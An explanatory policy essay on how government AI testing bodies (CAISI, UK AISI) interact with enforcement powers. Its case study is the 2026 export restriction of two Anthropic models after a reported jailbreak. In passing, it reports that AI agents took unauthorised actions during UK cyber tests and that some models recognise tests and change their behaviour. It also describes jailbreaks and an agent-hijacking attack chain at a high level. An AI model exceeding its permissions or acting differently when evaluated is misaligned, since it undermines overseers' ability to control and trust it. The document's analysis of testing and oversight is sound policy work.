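# When a government both tests an AI model and enforces against it

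## When does government testing of an AI model conflict with government enforcement?

Since 2023 the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union have each set up a public body to examine the most capable AI models. Part of the work is pre-deployment testing, in which an outside body tests a model's capabilities and safeguards before the developer (the company that trains the model) releases it. Safeguards are the measures that stop a released model from helping with dangerous requests. The same governments have, or are considering, enforcement power over developers, meaning legal authority to compel information, restrict or withdraw a model, or impose penalties. A developer may therefore be showing the faults in an unfinished model to a government that can punish it for them.

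Testing and enforcement do not always conflict. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* mentions the US testing body's published evaluation of a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The testers did not need DeepSeek's help, because anyone can download its models. Testing and enforcement conflict when testers depend on a developer for things they cannot get elsewhere, and when what they learn can reach an official with power over that developer. Testers nearly always depend on the developer before a model is launched.

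### What testers do with an unreleased model

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, wrote *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* in its first year. The paper distinguishes tests of what a model can do for somebody who wants to cause harm, for instance with biology, chemistry or hacking, from tests of how well the model's safeguards hold when somebody attacks them.

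The cheapest capability test is a bank of questions. Another language model grades the answers against a rubric that specialists wrote, and staff calibrate the grader against human experts' scores. To test hacking, the institute gives the model tools and a target computer system with a hidden "flag". The model passes if it finds the flag, so scoring is automatic. Specialists also probe the model by hand, which is known as red teaming. The slowest tests are studies that compare people working with the model's help against people who have only existing tools such as internet search.

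Government tests can produce concrete results. *Kicking the Tires* (Ball and Frazier, 2026) reports that UK AISI found Mythos, an Anthropic model, could run a 32-step attack on a corporate network with some reliability. The same attack would take people about 20 hours.

A model that refuses a question may still be able to answer it, and a determined user may get past the refusal. Testers therefore ask for a "helpful-only" version, one the developer has not trained to refuse, alongside the version meant for the public. According to the AI Security Institute, testers also need to switch safeguards on and off, train the model further themselves, and talk regularly with the developer's evaluators, including about its internal test results.

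The American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), gets similar access. (News reports since October 2026 use a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.) CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), within the Commerce Department. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, a notice from May 2026, reports more than 40 completed evaluations, including some of models that were unreleased at the time. Developers frequently provide versions with safeguards reduced or removed. Evaluators from across government may take part, and some testing can take place in classified settings.

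By this point the developer has given officials a version of its model without safeguards and, if the conversations went well, its own record of what went wrong. Both sides take precautions. UK AISI uses code names for each main company and testing exercise, and limits access to named staff who need it. It also wants a guarantee that the developer will not log what testers type, because a developer that knew the test questions could prepare for them.

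Testers also have little time. The AI Security Institute estimates that automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks including time to check and write up the results. Manual work after a worrying result adds another week or two, and expert red teaming after a large jump in capability can add several weeks more. Ball and Frazier suggest that developers might agree to testing two or three weeks before general release. President Trump's Executive Order 14409, signed in June 2026, provides for up to 30 days. The full sequence of tests can take longer than either period, so a serious problem found late may leave a choice between delaying the launch and releasing the model before testing is finished.

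The institute's staff thought the science too young for even a finished test to certify a model as safe. Rost (2026) argues in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* that an evaluation can show that a model has a capability but cannot prove that it lacks one, and that some models now recognise tests and change their behaviour. This is awkward for developers, because the firmest results a test can produce are the ones that count against them.

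### What enforcers can do

A tester without legal powers can only ask for documents, while an enforcement agency can demand documents and testimony and investigate whether a company broke the law. The agency may also be able to fine the company or take its product off the market. Losing the product is probably the bigger threat to a developer with a new model to sell. For example, according to Rost, the US Food and Drug Administration can recall a medical device, require new labelling, or withdraw the authorisation to sell it.

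The US government's powers over AI models are uneven. President Biden's 2023 order used the Defense Production Act of 1950 to require testing of AI models, but Trump rescinded the order in 2025. In May 2026, Ball and Frazier doubted that any president could lawfully compel developers to submit their models for vetting. The act lets officials take testimony and inspect a firm's books, but in their reading none of its provisions clearly covers making a firm hand over a model.

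Restricting a model proved quicker. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, can send a company an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that it needs a licence to provide a particular product to foreigners. The State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary licence applications, but BIS can send these letters without their formal sign-off, its head, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress in July 2026 (S&P Global, 2026). In June 2026, the Commerce Department restricted foreign access to two Anthropic models, which Lawfare called the first use of US export controls on an AI model. But Anthropic said it had already done testing with officials, according to the Cato Institute (2026).

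### Why one government wants both powers

An agency that can restrict AI models needs a way to know which ones to restrict. At the July hearing, a member of Congress pressed Kessler on whether BIS had done its own analysis of the Anthropic models. He answered that assessment was the job of another part of the Commerce Department, and cited CAISI. Export-control officials generally don't know how to break a language model's safeguards, and building a second laboratory to do the same work would be wasteful. Developers also have an interest in government testing. Anthropic accepts that a government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but wants the process to be "grounded in technical facts", which requires someone to establish those facts.

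A government that can only test a model may learn that it is dangerous and still be unable to stop its launch. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026) makes roughly this complaint in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, crediting Trump's order with building the framework of a workable regime but faulting it for leaving participation voluntary. In the order, Trump also disclaimed any authority to create licensing or preclearance requirements, as the law firm Alston & Bird stresses. When a congressman asked what would make the next developer come forward, Kessler said companies now knew that BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the order's pathway.

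The threat may not be necessary. Ball and Frazier think developers have their own reasons to cooperate, chiefly the fear of headlines about a company that skipped federal testing before a wave of cyberattacks. But another of those reasons is that a voluntary scheme is the most likely way to avoid a mandatory one, so even the case for voluntary testing relies a little on the possibility of compulsion. A threat strong enough to make developers take part may also make them careful about what they share.

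Other fields combine testing and enforcement. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) gives the example of the US road-safety regulator, which crash-tests cars, publishes the data and writes national safety standards. The comparison is limited, because anyone can buy a car to test, but an unreleased model with its safeguards off is not for sale.

### Three arrangements

Governments differ in how far they separate testing from enforcement. The European Union combines them in the European Commission, whose AI Office supervises general-purpose AI models under the EU AI Act. The office can evaluate a model, and the Commission can fine its developer. This keeps findings from getting lost between departments, but a developer answering the office's questions is talking to its enforcer from the first meeting, so it has good reason to bring a lawyer.

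The US Commerce Department includes both CAISI, which tests AI models, and BIS, which imposes restrictions, and both answer to the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. CAISI is the government's main point of contact for AI companies that want their models tested, and by May 2026 it had agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. *FY27 BIS Budget* (Kessler, 2026) describes the mission of BIS as guarding the country's critical technology and supply chains. CAISI has a budget of $10 million a year, according to ABC News, while BIS has asked Congress to raise its enforcement funding from $122 million to $301 million.

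A secretary who wants to know what the testers found can ask them, even though the two offices are formally separate. The National Security Agency, an intelligence agency, also has a role. Under Executive Order 14409, its director sets a classified threshold for cyber capabilities and decides which models meet it. The government asks for access to these "covered frontier models" for up to 30 days before they go to trusted partners, organisations chosen to receive them ahead of general release. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that no outsider can catch the agency's errors.

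The White House has also moved closer to the testing agency. Reuters relayed a report that three senior CAISI officials would transfer there (*US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, 2026). The administration has not published its testing framework, and *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists unknowns that include which models the framework covers and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

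The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute tests models but cannot compel disclosure, require changes or block a launch. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), which uses the institute's earlier name, states that it is not a regulator, will not designate any system as safe and holds no responsibility for release decisions. It is much better funded than the other national tester, with £66 million a year by its own account. Developers may withdraw their cooperation at any time, and Rost points out that if one refuses access, no rule requires anyone to tell Parliament or the public.

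Findings from the British institute's tests can still reach enforcers, because the same founding paper says the institute will share them, as appropriate, with regulators and other countries. The law may also change. After AI agents took unauthorised actions during the institute's cyber tests in July 2026, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, defended voluntary testing but declined to rule out legislation, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*. A developer deciding what to show UK AISI today therefore can't be sure who might see it later.

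### One flaw, two weeks before launch

To illustrate the conflict, suppose a developer is two weeks from launching a model that is very good at writing software. Government testers have had access for a week and have reported nothing alarming. Then one of the developer's engineers finds a jailbreak, a way of prompting the model that gets past its safeguards. Anyone who splits a request into small, harmless-looking pieces can get working code for breaking into hospital networks.

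A developer that knows of a jailbreak has to decide whether to tell the government's testers. Telling them may bring help with a fix, but it also gives the government a reason to hold the model back. If the developer stays quiet, it can keep its launch date and hope that nobody else finds the jailbreak. A safe harbour, which promises no penalty or a lower one to those who disclose a problem and meet set conditions, might persuade the developer to disclose.

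Suppose instead that neither the engineer nor the testers found the jailbreak, and a few months after launch a criminal gang uses it to shut down a hospital. Somebody has to pay for the damage. The developer will say that the government tested the model, and the government will reply that it never promised the model was safe.

Or suppose the testers find the jailbreak themselves and have to write down how serious it is. The developer, whose goodwill they need for the next model, would like them to call it minor. A minister who has already praised the launch might want the same, while a minister who is feuding with the company might prefer "severe". If such pressure steers the testers away from their public purpose, the result is usually called regulatory capture.

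Whatever the testers call the finding, they now have a description of a working attack and of a company's mistake. The agency that helps hospitals defend themselves could use it to warn hospitals, and the enforcement agency could use it to stop the launch or build a case. Whether the testers may pass the finding to the enforcers, which is called a referral, depends on whether anyone has agreed to a use restriction, a rule that information given for one purpose, such as testing, may not be used for another, such as punishment.

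## What do the testing agreements promise, and what do they leave out?

Any use restriction would probably be in the agreement a developer signs before it hands over a model. Neither the American nor the British testers appear to have published one of these agreements in full, so outsiders rely on official announcements, press reports and what developers choose to disclose.

### The American agreements

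Anthropic and OpenAI signed the first two testing agreements in August 2024, with what was then the US AI Safety Institute. Each was a memorandum of understanding, a record of what two parties intend to do that usually isn't legally binding. The institute would get access to "major new models" before and after their public release, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress. The briefing also notes that the agreements provided for no public transparency about the tests, and that some frontier companies had not signed one.

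Access after release matters because any flaw the testers find then is in a product already on sale and in use. An enforcer can do more with such a flaw than with one in an unfinished model.

The Commerce Department has since renegotiated both 2024 agreements, as it disclosed on 5 May 2026 in the notice announcing its agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST said the new terms reflect the commerce secretary's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan, but did not say which clauses had changed. The secretary also oversees export enforcement. Developers now know that a new administration can ask for different terms.

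NIST gives several purposes for the agreements. One is "driving voluntary product improvements", which would appeal to developers. Another is "a clear understanding in government of AI capabilities", which has no obvious limit. A BIS official deciding whether a model needs an export licence could fairly claim to want that understanding.

The results are also meant to reach people outside CAISI. Evaluators from other agencies give regular feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of government experts on AI and national security that CAISI convenes. People at those agencies may therefore know about a finding before anyone has made a formal referral.

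### A flaw that the developer fixed

Sometimes the testing goes the way both sides would want. In September 2025 OpenAI published an account of its work with CAISI on ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a web browser and other software on a user's behalf. CAISI's staff had early access, which helped them learn how the system was built, and they later attacked the released version. They found two security flaws. OpenAI's other defences seemed to make both harmless, until the staff combined the flaws with a way of hijacking the agent. An attacker could then have controlled the computer the agent was using and impersonated the user on websites they had logged into. The attack worked about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day of receiving the report.

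In the same account, OpenAI credited UK AISI with more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse, some of which led to engineering fixes.

This is good evidence that government testers can find things a developer's own staff have missed, but weaker evidence about how testing works when the developer has something to fear. OpenAI wrote the account and chose what to put in it. The flaws CAISI found were also of a kind that an engineer can patch in a day, and in 2025 the US government had not yet used export controls against an American company's model. A developer that can't patch a flaw before launch is in a very different position.

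### The British arrangements

Leading developers have let UK AISI test their models before release, but only voluntarily, as Stan (2026) notes in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* cites press reports that an earlier British government planned to make the companies' voluntary safety commitments legally binding and to turn UK AISI into an arm's-length body, which ministers fund but do not run day to day. By the autumn of 2026, neither change had given UK AISI the power to demand models.

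Put side by side, the terms that the public can know are thin:

| Term | CAISI | UK AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Major new models, frequently with safeguards reduced or removed | Whatever each developer agrees to provide |
| Timing | Before and after release, with no minimum period announced | Usually before release, with no minimum period announced |
| Confidentiality | Classified testing is possible; other terms unpublished | Code names and limits on staff access; contract terms unpublished |
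| Publication | No public transparency under the 2024 agreements | Some results appear publicly, with no known duty to publish |
| Feedback | Intended to help developers improve their products | Reports of weaknesses go to the developer |
| Withdrawal | Terms unpublished | The developer can stop cooperating at any time |
| Use by enforcers | No published limit | The institute may share findings with regulators where appropriate |

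The last row is the most important here. Neither government has publicly promised to keep test results from enforcers. An ordinary confidentiality clause would not be enough, because it keeps findings from outsiders such as competitors, hackers and newspapers. CAISI could comply with one and still tell BIS what it found, since both belong to the same department. Kessler told Congress that assessing models was the job of CAISI's side of the department, which suggests that BIS expects to rely on the testers' work.

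The unpublished texts may contain a stronger promise. If they do, it is somewhat surprising that nobody has mentioned it, since a written guarantee against enforcement would help recruit reluctant developers.

### What Executive Order 14409 provides

The Federal Register published Trump's June 2026 order in full as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Section 3 gave the Treasury, the Department of War (through the National Security Agency, or NSA) and Homeland Security (through its cybersecurity agency) 60 days to design a testing scheme. The Commerce Department, where CAISI's experienced testers work, got only a consulting role.

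Under Section 3(a), the NSA's director sets the classified threshold for covered frontier models after consulting other officials, including the national cyber director, who heads the White House office for cybersecurity. Officials share their assessments with developers "as appropriate". A developer may therefore submit a model without knowing the threshold, and may not learn afterwards how close the model came to it.

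Under the voluntary scheme in Section 3(b), developers can hand over a covered model for up to 30 days, ask the government whether a model in development counts as covered, and help the government choose the trusted partners. These partners get early access, which is supposed to let them strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure before attackers have the same tools. The Congressional Research Service warns that participating companies may face "more probing questions about model architecture, training data, and red-teaming results". Red-teaming results are a developer's own record of how people broke its model, so they are among the documents an enforcer would most like to read.

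The order does provide some protection. Section 3(b)(ii) makes the access subject to "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure. Most of these concern leaks and theft, but "use" is the closest thing to a use restriction in any of the public American texts. It could mean that officials may use the model and what they learn from it only for testing, or something much narrower, such as that staff may not use the model for their own work. The order leaves that choice to whoever decides what is "appropriate".

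Two other provisions make it unwise to rely on that word. In section 5(a), Trump preserved the legal authority of every department and agency, including BIS's authority over exports. In section 5(c), he specified that the order creates no right that a private party could enforce in court against the government. Most executive orders end with similar clauses, so these are not evidence of a plan against AI developers. But they mean that a company could not sue under the order if officials used a test result against it. It would have to sue under a contract or another law.

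The order's disclaimer of licensing and preclearance is in section 3(c). Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department restricted two Anthropic models, and the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the administration's actions a "stark contradiction" of the disclaimer. This seems a fair description of what developers experienced, but it is less clear as a point of law. Section 3(c) limits only what section 3 authorises, and the department acted under export-control law, which section 5 left unchanged. The president can therefore truthfully say that the order created no licence requirement, even while one of his departments imposes one under other law.

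The left-leaning think tank argues that the steps add up to a licensing system, though it does not claim that any single step created one. Its best evidence is how OpenAI then released GPT-5.6. On 25 June, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that two White House offices had asked the company to release the model only to a small group of government-approved partners at first. OpenAI confirmed the next day that it was starting with a limited preview at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. In July the administration approved a broad release.

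The White House disputes the description. According to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, an official denied to CNBC that Washington approves new models and described the scheme as voluntary. OpenAI's statement establishes that the government asked and the company complied, but not why it complied. The company may have feared being treated as Anthropic was, as the Center for American Progress believes, or it may have found the security argument persuasive or wanted to stay on good terms with a large customer.

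### The framework that outsiders cannot read

Officials finished the voluntary framework on time, at the end of July 2026. On 4 August they presented it to a group of companies that included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia. Axios first reported, in *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), that officials did not plan to publish it. The order does not require them to.

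Some of the contents have leaked. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, describes a scheme for closed models, which users can reach only through the developer's own service. A covered model must have state-of-the-art capabilities and present a national security risk, but a person familiar with the briefing told Nolan that officials had not clearly defined either phrase. A mix of administration officials runs the review. The government reportedly wants models as close to launch-ready as possible, rather than early checkpoints (versions saved partway through training).

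Asking for nearly finished models eases the conflict between testing and enforcement in one way and worsens it in another. The developer has less to hide, because it has had time to fix the embarrassing faults before any official sees them. But any remaining faults are found when fixing them is most likely to delay the launch.

During the review, the model sits in a high-security environment that logs access in detail, and the framework reportedly limits access by the developer's own employees. Nolan thinks this limit may be beneficial, because earlier proposals for regulating AI often ignored the risks of a company using an unreleased model internally. But UK AISI's staff found that they needed regular conversations with the developer's evaluators, who will be less helpful if they can't run the model themselves. A developer could also lose up to a month in which its own staff might have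 found more flaws.

Smaller firms complain mostly about not knowing the rules. Companies that officials did not brief may stay out of the government's review because they know too little about it, according to Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026). Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, notes that officials largely left open-source developers out of the preview. Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are unsure whether they could submit a model. Some worry that customers will prefer closed models that seem to have the government's approval.

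The exclusion could also help open-weight developers trying to catch up with the leaders. They face fewer hurdles, and the framework explicitly leaves open models unrestricted after release, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China*. The fear about customers is a forecast, and nobody has yet shown that customers are switching for this reason. The complaint about secrecy is stronger because it doesn't depend on a forecast. A company left out of the discussions has to decide whether to hand over its best model without knowing who will see the results.

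Groups on the left and the right have jointly asked the White House to release the framework's text. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit critical of the administration, requested it on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone ask for federal records, and sued on 1 September. The group argues that the executive branch is choosing which companies can release their products and which customers get them, with no oversight from Congress or the public (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). In September, the two sides agreed on which documents the group wanted. The government then declined to produce them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

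Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarises the list that came with the government's refusal, dated 30 October. The government found 30 records totalling 60 pages and withheld them all. The framework itself is only seven pages long. The government pointed to a draft executive order from May as the framework's legal authority, but withheld that too.

The other 28 records are messages to AI developers, nearly all of them emails, identifying the trusted partners cleared to receive a covered model before release. The earliest dates from 25 June, five weeks before the framework was complete, so the government was clearing recipients while it was still writing the rules. The messages also help explain the White House's denial, because officials can say that they do not approve releases and still decide who gets a model first. For a developer with large customers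 waiting, the power to decide who goes first may matter nearly as much as the power to approve a release.

The government cited national security, confidential business information and the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 among its grounds for keeping records from the public. The 2015 law encourages companies to tell the government about cyber threats and, with some exceptions, bars agencies from using what companies share under it to regulate their lawful activities. The government has not said publicly whether this restriction would apply to a jailbreak found in a model test.

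The seven pages may include a use restriction, as the word "use" in the order might suggest. The companies at the August briefing presumably know whether they do, but other developers do not. If officials broke such a promise, outsiders would have no text to hold them to.

### Washington first, then London

In early September 2026, a few weeks after the framework was finished, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had not given UK AISI its Mythos 5.1 model before launch. This was the first time a developer had withheld a major model from the institute in this way, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. Comparable American organisations got access. Anthropic did not explain why it left the institute out, but said in its announcement that it was coordinating with the US government to reach more partners at home and abroad.

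A likely explanation followed on 24 September, when Politico's Sophia Cai and Joseph Bambridge reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until the US government had tested them. Politico relied on a senior administration official and a person familiar with the matter, according to the Reuters summary in Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). Stan reports that a British official confirmed the story to Bloomberg the next day.

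The stated aim was to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners. This is a sensible concern with a model that is good at finding software vulnerabilities, although a government laboratory with tight access rules is not the most likely source of an attack. The official also told Politico that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model". That is hard to reconcile with the Financial Times' report that Mythos 5.1 was the first major model that Britain did not test before launch. Either the policy was newer than the official suggested, or earlier models went to American testers first and still reached British testers before launch.

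The request may follow from the order, under which the government sees a covered model before "other trusted partners" do. But in August it was still unclear whether a foreign government could be a trusted partner, and in October Conner still listed sharing models with other governments among the open questions.

By then the White House had apparently reversed the request. The Telegraph reported the reversal on 11 October, and said developers could again give UK AISI early access without coming into conflict with the administration. The Straits Times carried the Reuters version of the story, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Reuters had asked Trump's representatives, OpenAI and Anthropic for comment and received no immediate reply.

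If Politico's account is right, the White House could interrupt British testing without a law, a formal order or a breach of contract. UK AISI had no right to the model, so Anthropic broke no rule by withholding it. Anthropic also had good reason to take the request seriously, since the US government had restricted two of its models in June. UK AISI has no enforcement power, which ought to make it easier for developers to talk to, but its access still depended on a government that does. The October reversal lets developers share their models with UK AISI again, but the White House could still make the same request about the next model.

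## What happened when the US government tested two models and then restricted them?

In June 2026, Anthropic took its two most capable models offline for every customer, three days after launch, to comply with a government order. Government testers had examined the safeguards on one of them beforehand. Anthropic therefore already knew how damaging a dispute with officials could be when the White House later reportedly asked it to keep new models from British testers.

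### Testing and launch

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Mythos 5 is very good at finding and exploiting flaws in software, and Anthropic gave it only to members of Project Glasswing, a group of organisations that use it for defence. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with classifiers, smaller AI systems that check each exchange for risky requests. When a classifier flags a request, such as one about hacking or biology, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers it instead, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Because Fable and Mythos share a model, anyone who got past Fable's safeguards might get the hacking abilities of Mythos.

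The US government, UK AISI, private firms and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours in total attacking those safeguards in the weeks before launch, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). None found a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of hacking abilities at once. Outsiders competing for rewards also failed to find one in more than 1,000 hours, the company said in launch-day remarks reported in ITPro's *Anthropic just launched Claude Fable 5*. Anthropic warned at launch that narrower jailbreaks were likely and that somebody would probably find a universal one eventually.

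One anonymous source close to Anthropic told Reuters reporter Freifeld that the government had tested Fable 5 and approved its deployment. It isn't clear what "approved" could have meant, because Trump had signed the executive order on testing only a week before the launch and officials were still designing the framework. Perhaps the testers raised no objection. Officials do seem to have cared about the launch, though. According to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, several sources said the government had told Anthropic that Fable 5 would be the first test case for the order.

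### From a jailbreak report to a worldwide shutdown

The complaint came from Amazon, which has invested billions of dollars in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says Amazon's researchers had found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, alerted the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed in Tech Times' *Amazon Triggered Claude Fable 5 Shutdown* (2026). Other companies may have complained too. Fox Business mentions five that were testing the release alongside Amazon.

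On Friday 12 June, after a series of phone calls, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, sent Anthropic a letter, which arrived at 5:21 pm. Anthropic now needed a licence before any foreign national, including its own foreign employees, could use either model inside or outside the United States. Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if the company failed to comply, according to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn.

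Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. Even if it had been able to, the order would have shut out UK AISI, which had just helped test the safeguards.

### An unusually broad letter

Lutnick had used one of BIS's private is-informed letters. The licence requirement in such a letter applies immediately, and BIS does not have to publish a draft rule or invite comments first. BIS has mostly used these letters for computer chips and chip-making equipment going to China. It sent one to Nvidia in 2025, according to *License to model* (2026), an analysis by the law firm HSF Kramer. Such letters usually concern particular buyers, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the breadth of Lutnick's letter "unprecedented".

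Lutnick relied on two legal grounds, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that lets the department place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation about products that might end up with military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. Lutnick applied the requirement to every foreign person worldwide, although the regulation is tied to those countries.

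He also treated using a model over the internet as a kind of export. A Fable customer types a request and gets an answer, but never receives the model's weights, the numbers that make it work. BIS had told companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software is not an export if it transfers no technology or source code. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests its members did not think the department already had that power.

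The department's case is harder still for foreigners inside the United States. Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner on American soil counts as exporting it to that person's home country, but it is unclear whether answering a prompt releases the technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers the department's likely reply that a rival can ask a model huge numbers of questions and train a copy on the answers, a practice known as distillation. The essay compares this to ordinary software. A determined engineer can work backwards from a finished program to something like its source code, yet the deemed-export rule expressly excludes finished programs. It would be odd to treat the mere possibility of copying more strictly for AI models.

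In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) was more sympathetic and thought the legal authority at least plausible. Export law covers information needed to develop or use controlled items, and some controlled items are tools for cyberattacks, so a model's answer about how to build such a tool might itself be controlled technology. The legal case for banning all foreign access would then depend on whether Anthropic's safeguards stopped such answers, which would make the testers' findings important evidence about whether the order was lawful. But Rozenshtein was writing the day before Bloomberg published the letter. The theory fits the letter less well, because Lutnick restricted the two models themselves and did not mention particular kinds of answer.

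No court seems likely to settle the question soon. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its powers. Lutnick withdrew the controls a week later, which probably left the judge with little to strike down.

### Two accounts of one Friday

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers and was previously the White House's AI chief, gave the administration's account on X the next day. He wrote that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found a jailbreak, that officials asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or withdraw the model, and that the administration "reluctantly" imposed the controls after Amodei declined, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken*. IAPP's *The global implications of the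 White House's export controls on Anthropic* reports that a senior White House official told Politico the administration had spent hours "begging" Anthropic to cooperate and turned to export controls only when that failed.

A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that officials gave no details in their first call and asked the company to take Fable down within 90 minutes. The source also said Anthropic never refused to fix anything. In its public statement, the company said the government had provided only "verbal evidence" of a narrow jailbreak that essentially consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws.

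The two accounts agree that officials asked Anthropic to take the model down and that it stayed up. They disagree about whether officials told the company enough to act on and whether the company dismissed their concerns. Even by the administration's account, the argument lasted hours rather than days. A company can switch off a model in that time, but it is hard to see how Anthropic could have diagnosed the flaw and tested a fix.

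The administration's reasons also varied. Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) reported that, on the day of the order, an official said the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own national security systems. Fixing Fable would not have met that condition. Sacks said the restriction should end once Anthropic patched the jailbreak. Lutnick's letter was about foreign military intelligence, and Semafor reported a suspicion that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic said the White House never raised that suspicion when they discussed the jailbreak.

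Officials had considered export controls a few weeks earlier, because Anthropic had given a South Korean telecommunications company access to Mythos. They held off after Anthropic revoked that access (Duncan, 2026, *Lawmakers demand answers on the administration’s Anthropic restrictions*). Amazon's report may therefore have prompted a step that some officials already had in mind. Others suspected that the administration was punishing Anthropic for its separate dispute with the Pentagon, which Sacks denied.

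### How serious was the jailbreak?

Anthropic had a good answer on the technical question. It gave the tasks in Amazon's report to other models, and several that were weaker than Fable, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, even the small and much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration of an attack, so a criminal didn't need to jailbreak Fable to get this particular help.

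Anthropic attributed the result to how it sets its classifiers. It sets them to block some requests that are probably harmless, because a borderline request may turn out to be dangerous, and it calls this a safety margin. Anthropic says the jailbreak got into this margin and unlocked routine defensive work, but nothing an attacker would value.

Anthropic was judging its own product and had a lot of money at stake. But its claim is specific, and Amazon or CAISI could check it by running the same tests. The claim also has some outside support. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* reports that a security researcher who reviewed the findings thought Amazon's staff had been "asking questions normal defenders would ask AI". More than 80 security executives and experts signed an open letter asking the administration to lift the restrictions.

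The company's statement on 12 June counts slightly against it. The statement described the jailbreak as a way to identify "minor vulnerabilities" and did not mention any attack code, which the company mentioned only in its account of 30 June.

On the other side, Fox Business reported the claim that the workaround unlocked Mythos's full cyber abilities, but nobody has published evidence for it. Officials could still argue that on a Friday afternoon they had no way of knowing how much the method would unlock, and that a brief shutdown was safer than waiting to find out. This is a reasonable argument for a pause of a few days, but a weaker one for keeping the controls in place for two and a half weeks when the government's own testers were available to check.

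### How the restriction ended

Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost every day after the order. On 26 June Lutnick allowed more than 100 American institutions, including large companies and government agencies, to use Mythos 5 again, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Foreign employees of those institutions and of Anthropic could use it too. So the model with fewer safeguards came back first, presumably because officials could choose who received it.

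Lutnick could change the list of approved organisations "at any time" and reserved the right to adjust the licence requirements if circumstances changed, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Fable 5 stayed offline.

Meanwhile, Anthropic trained a new classifier to recognise the behaviour in Amazon's report, and Anthropic says it blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. That figure covers only this technique, so it does not show how well Fable would resist a jailbreak that nobody has reported yet. The new classifier also causes more interruptions to harmless coding and debugging.

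CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong", according to the same post. CAISI does not appear to have published its own assessment, so the public has to rely on Anthropic's account. If that account is accurate, it is awkward for the Commerce Department, because the department's own testers thought highly of the safeguards Fable had when Lutnick restricted it.

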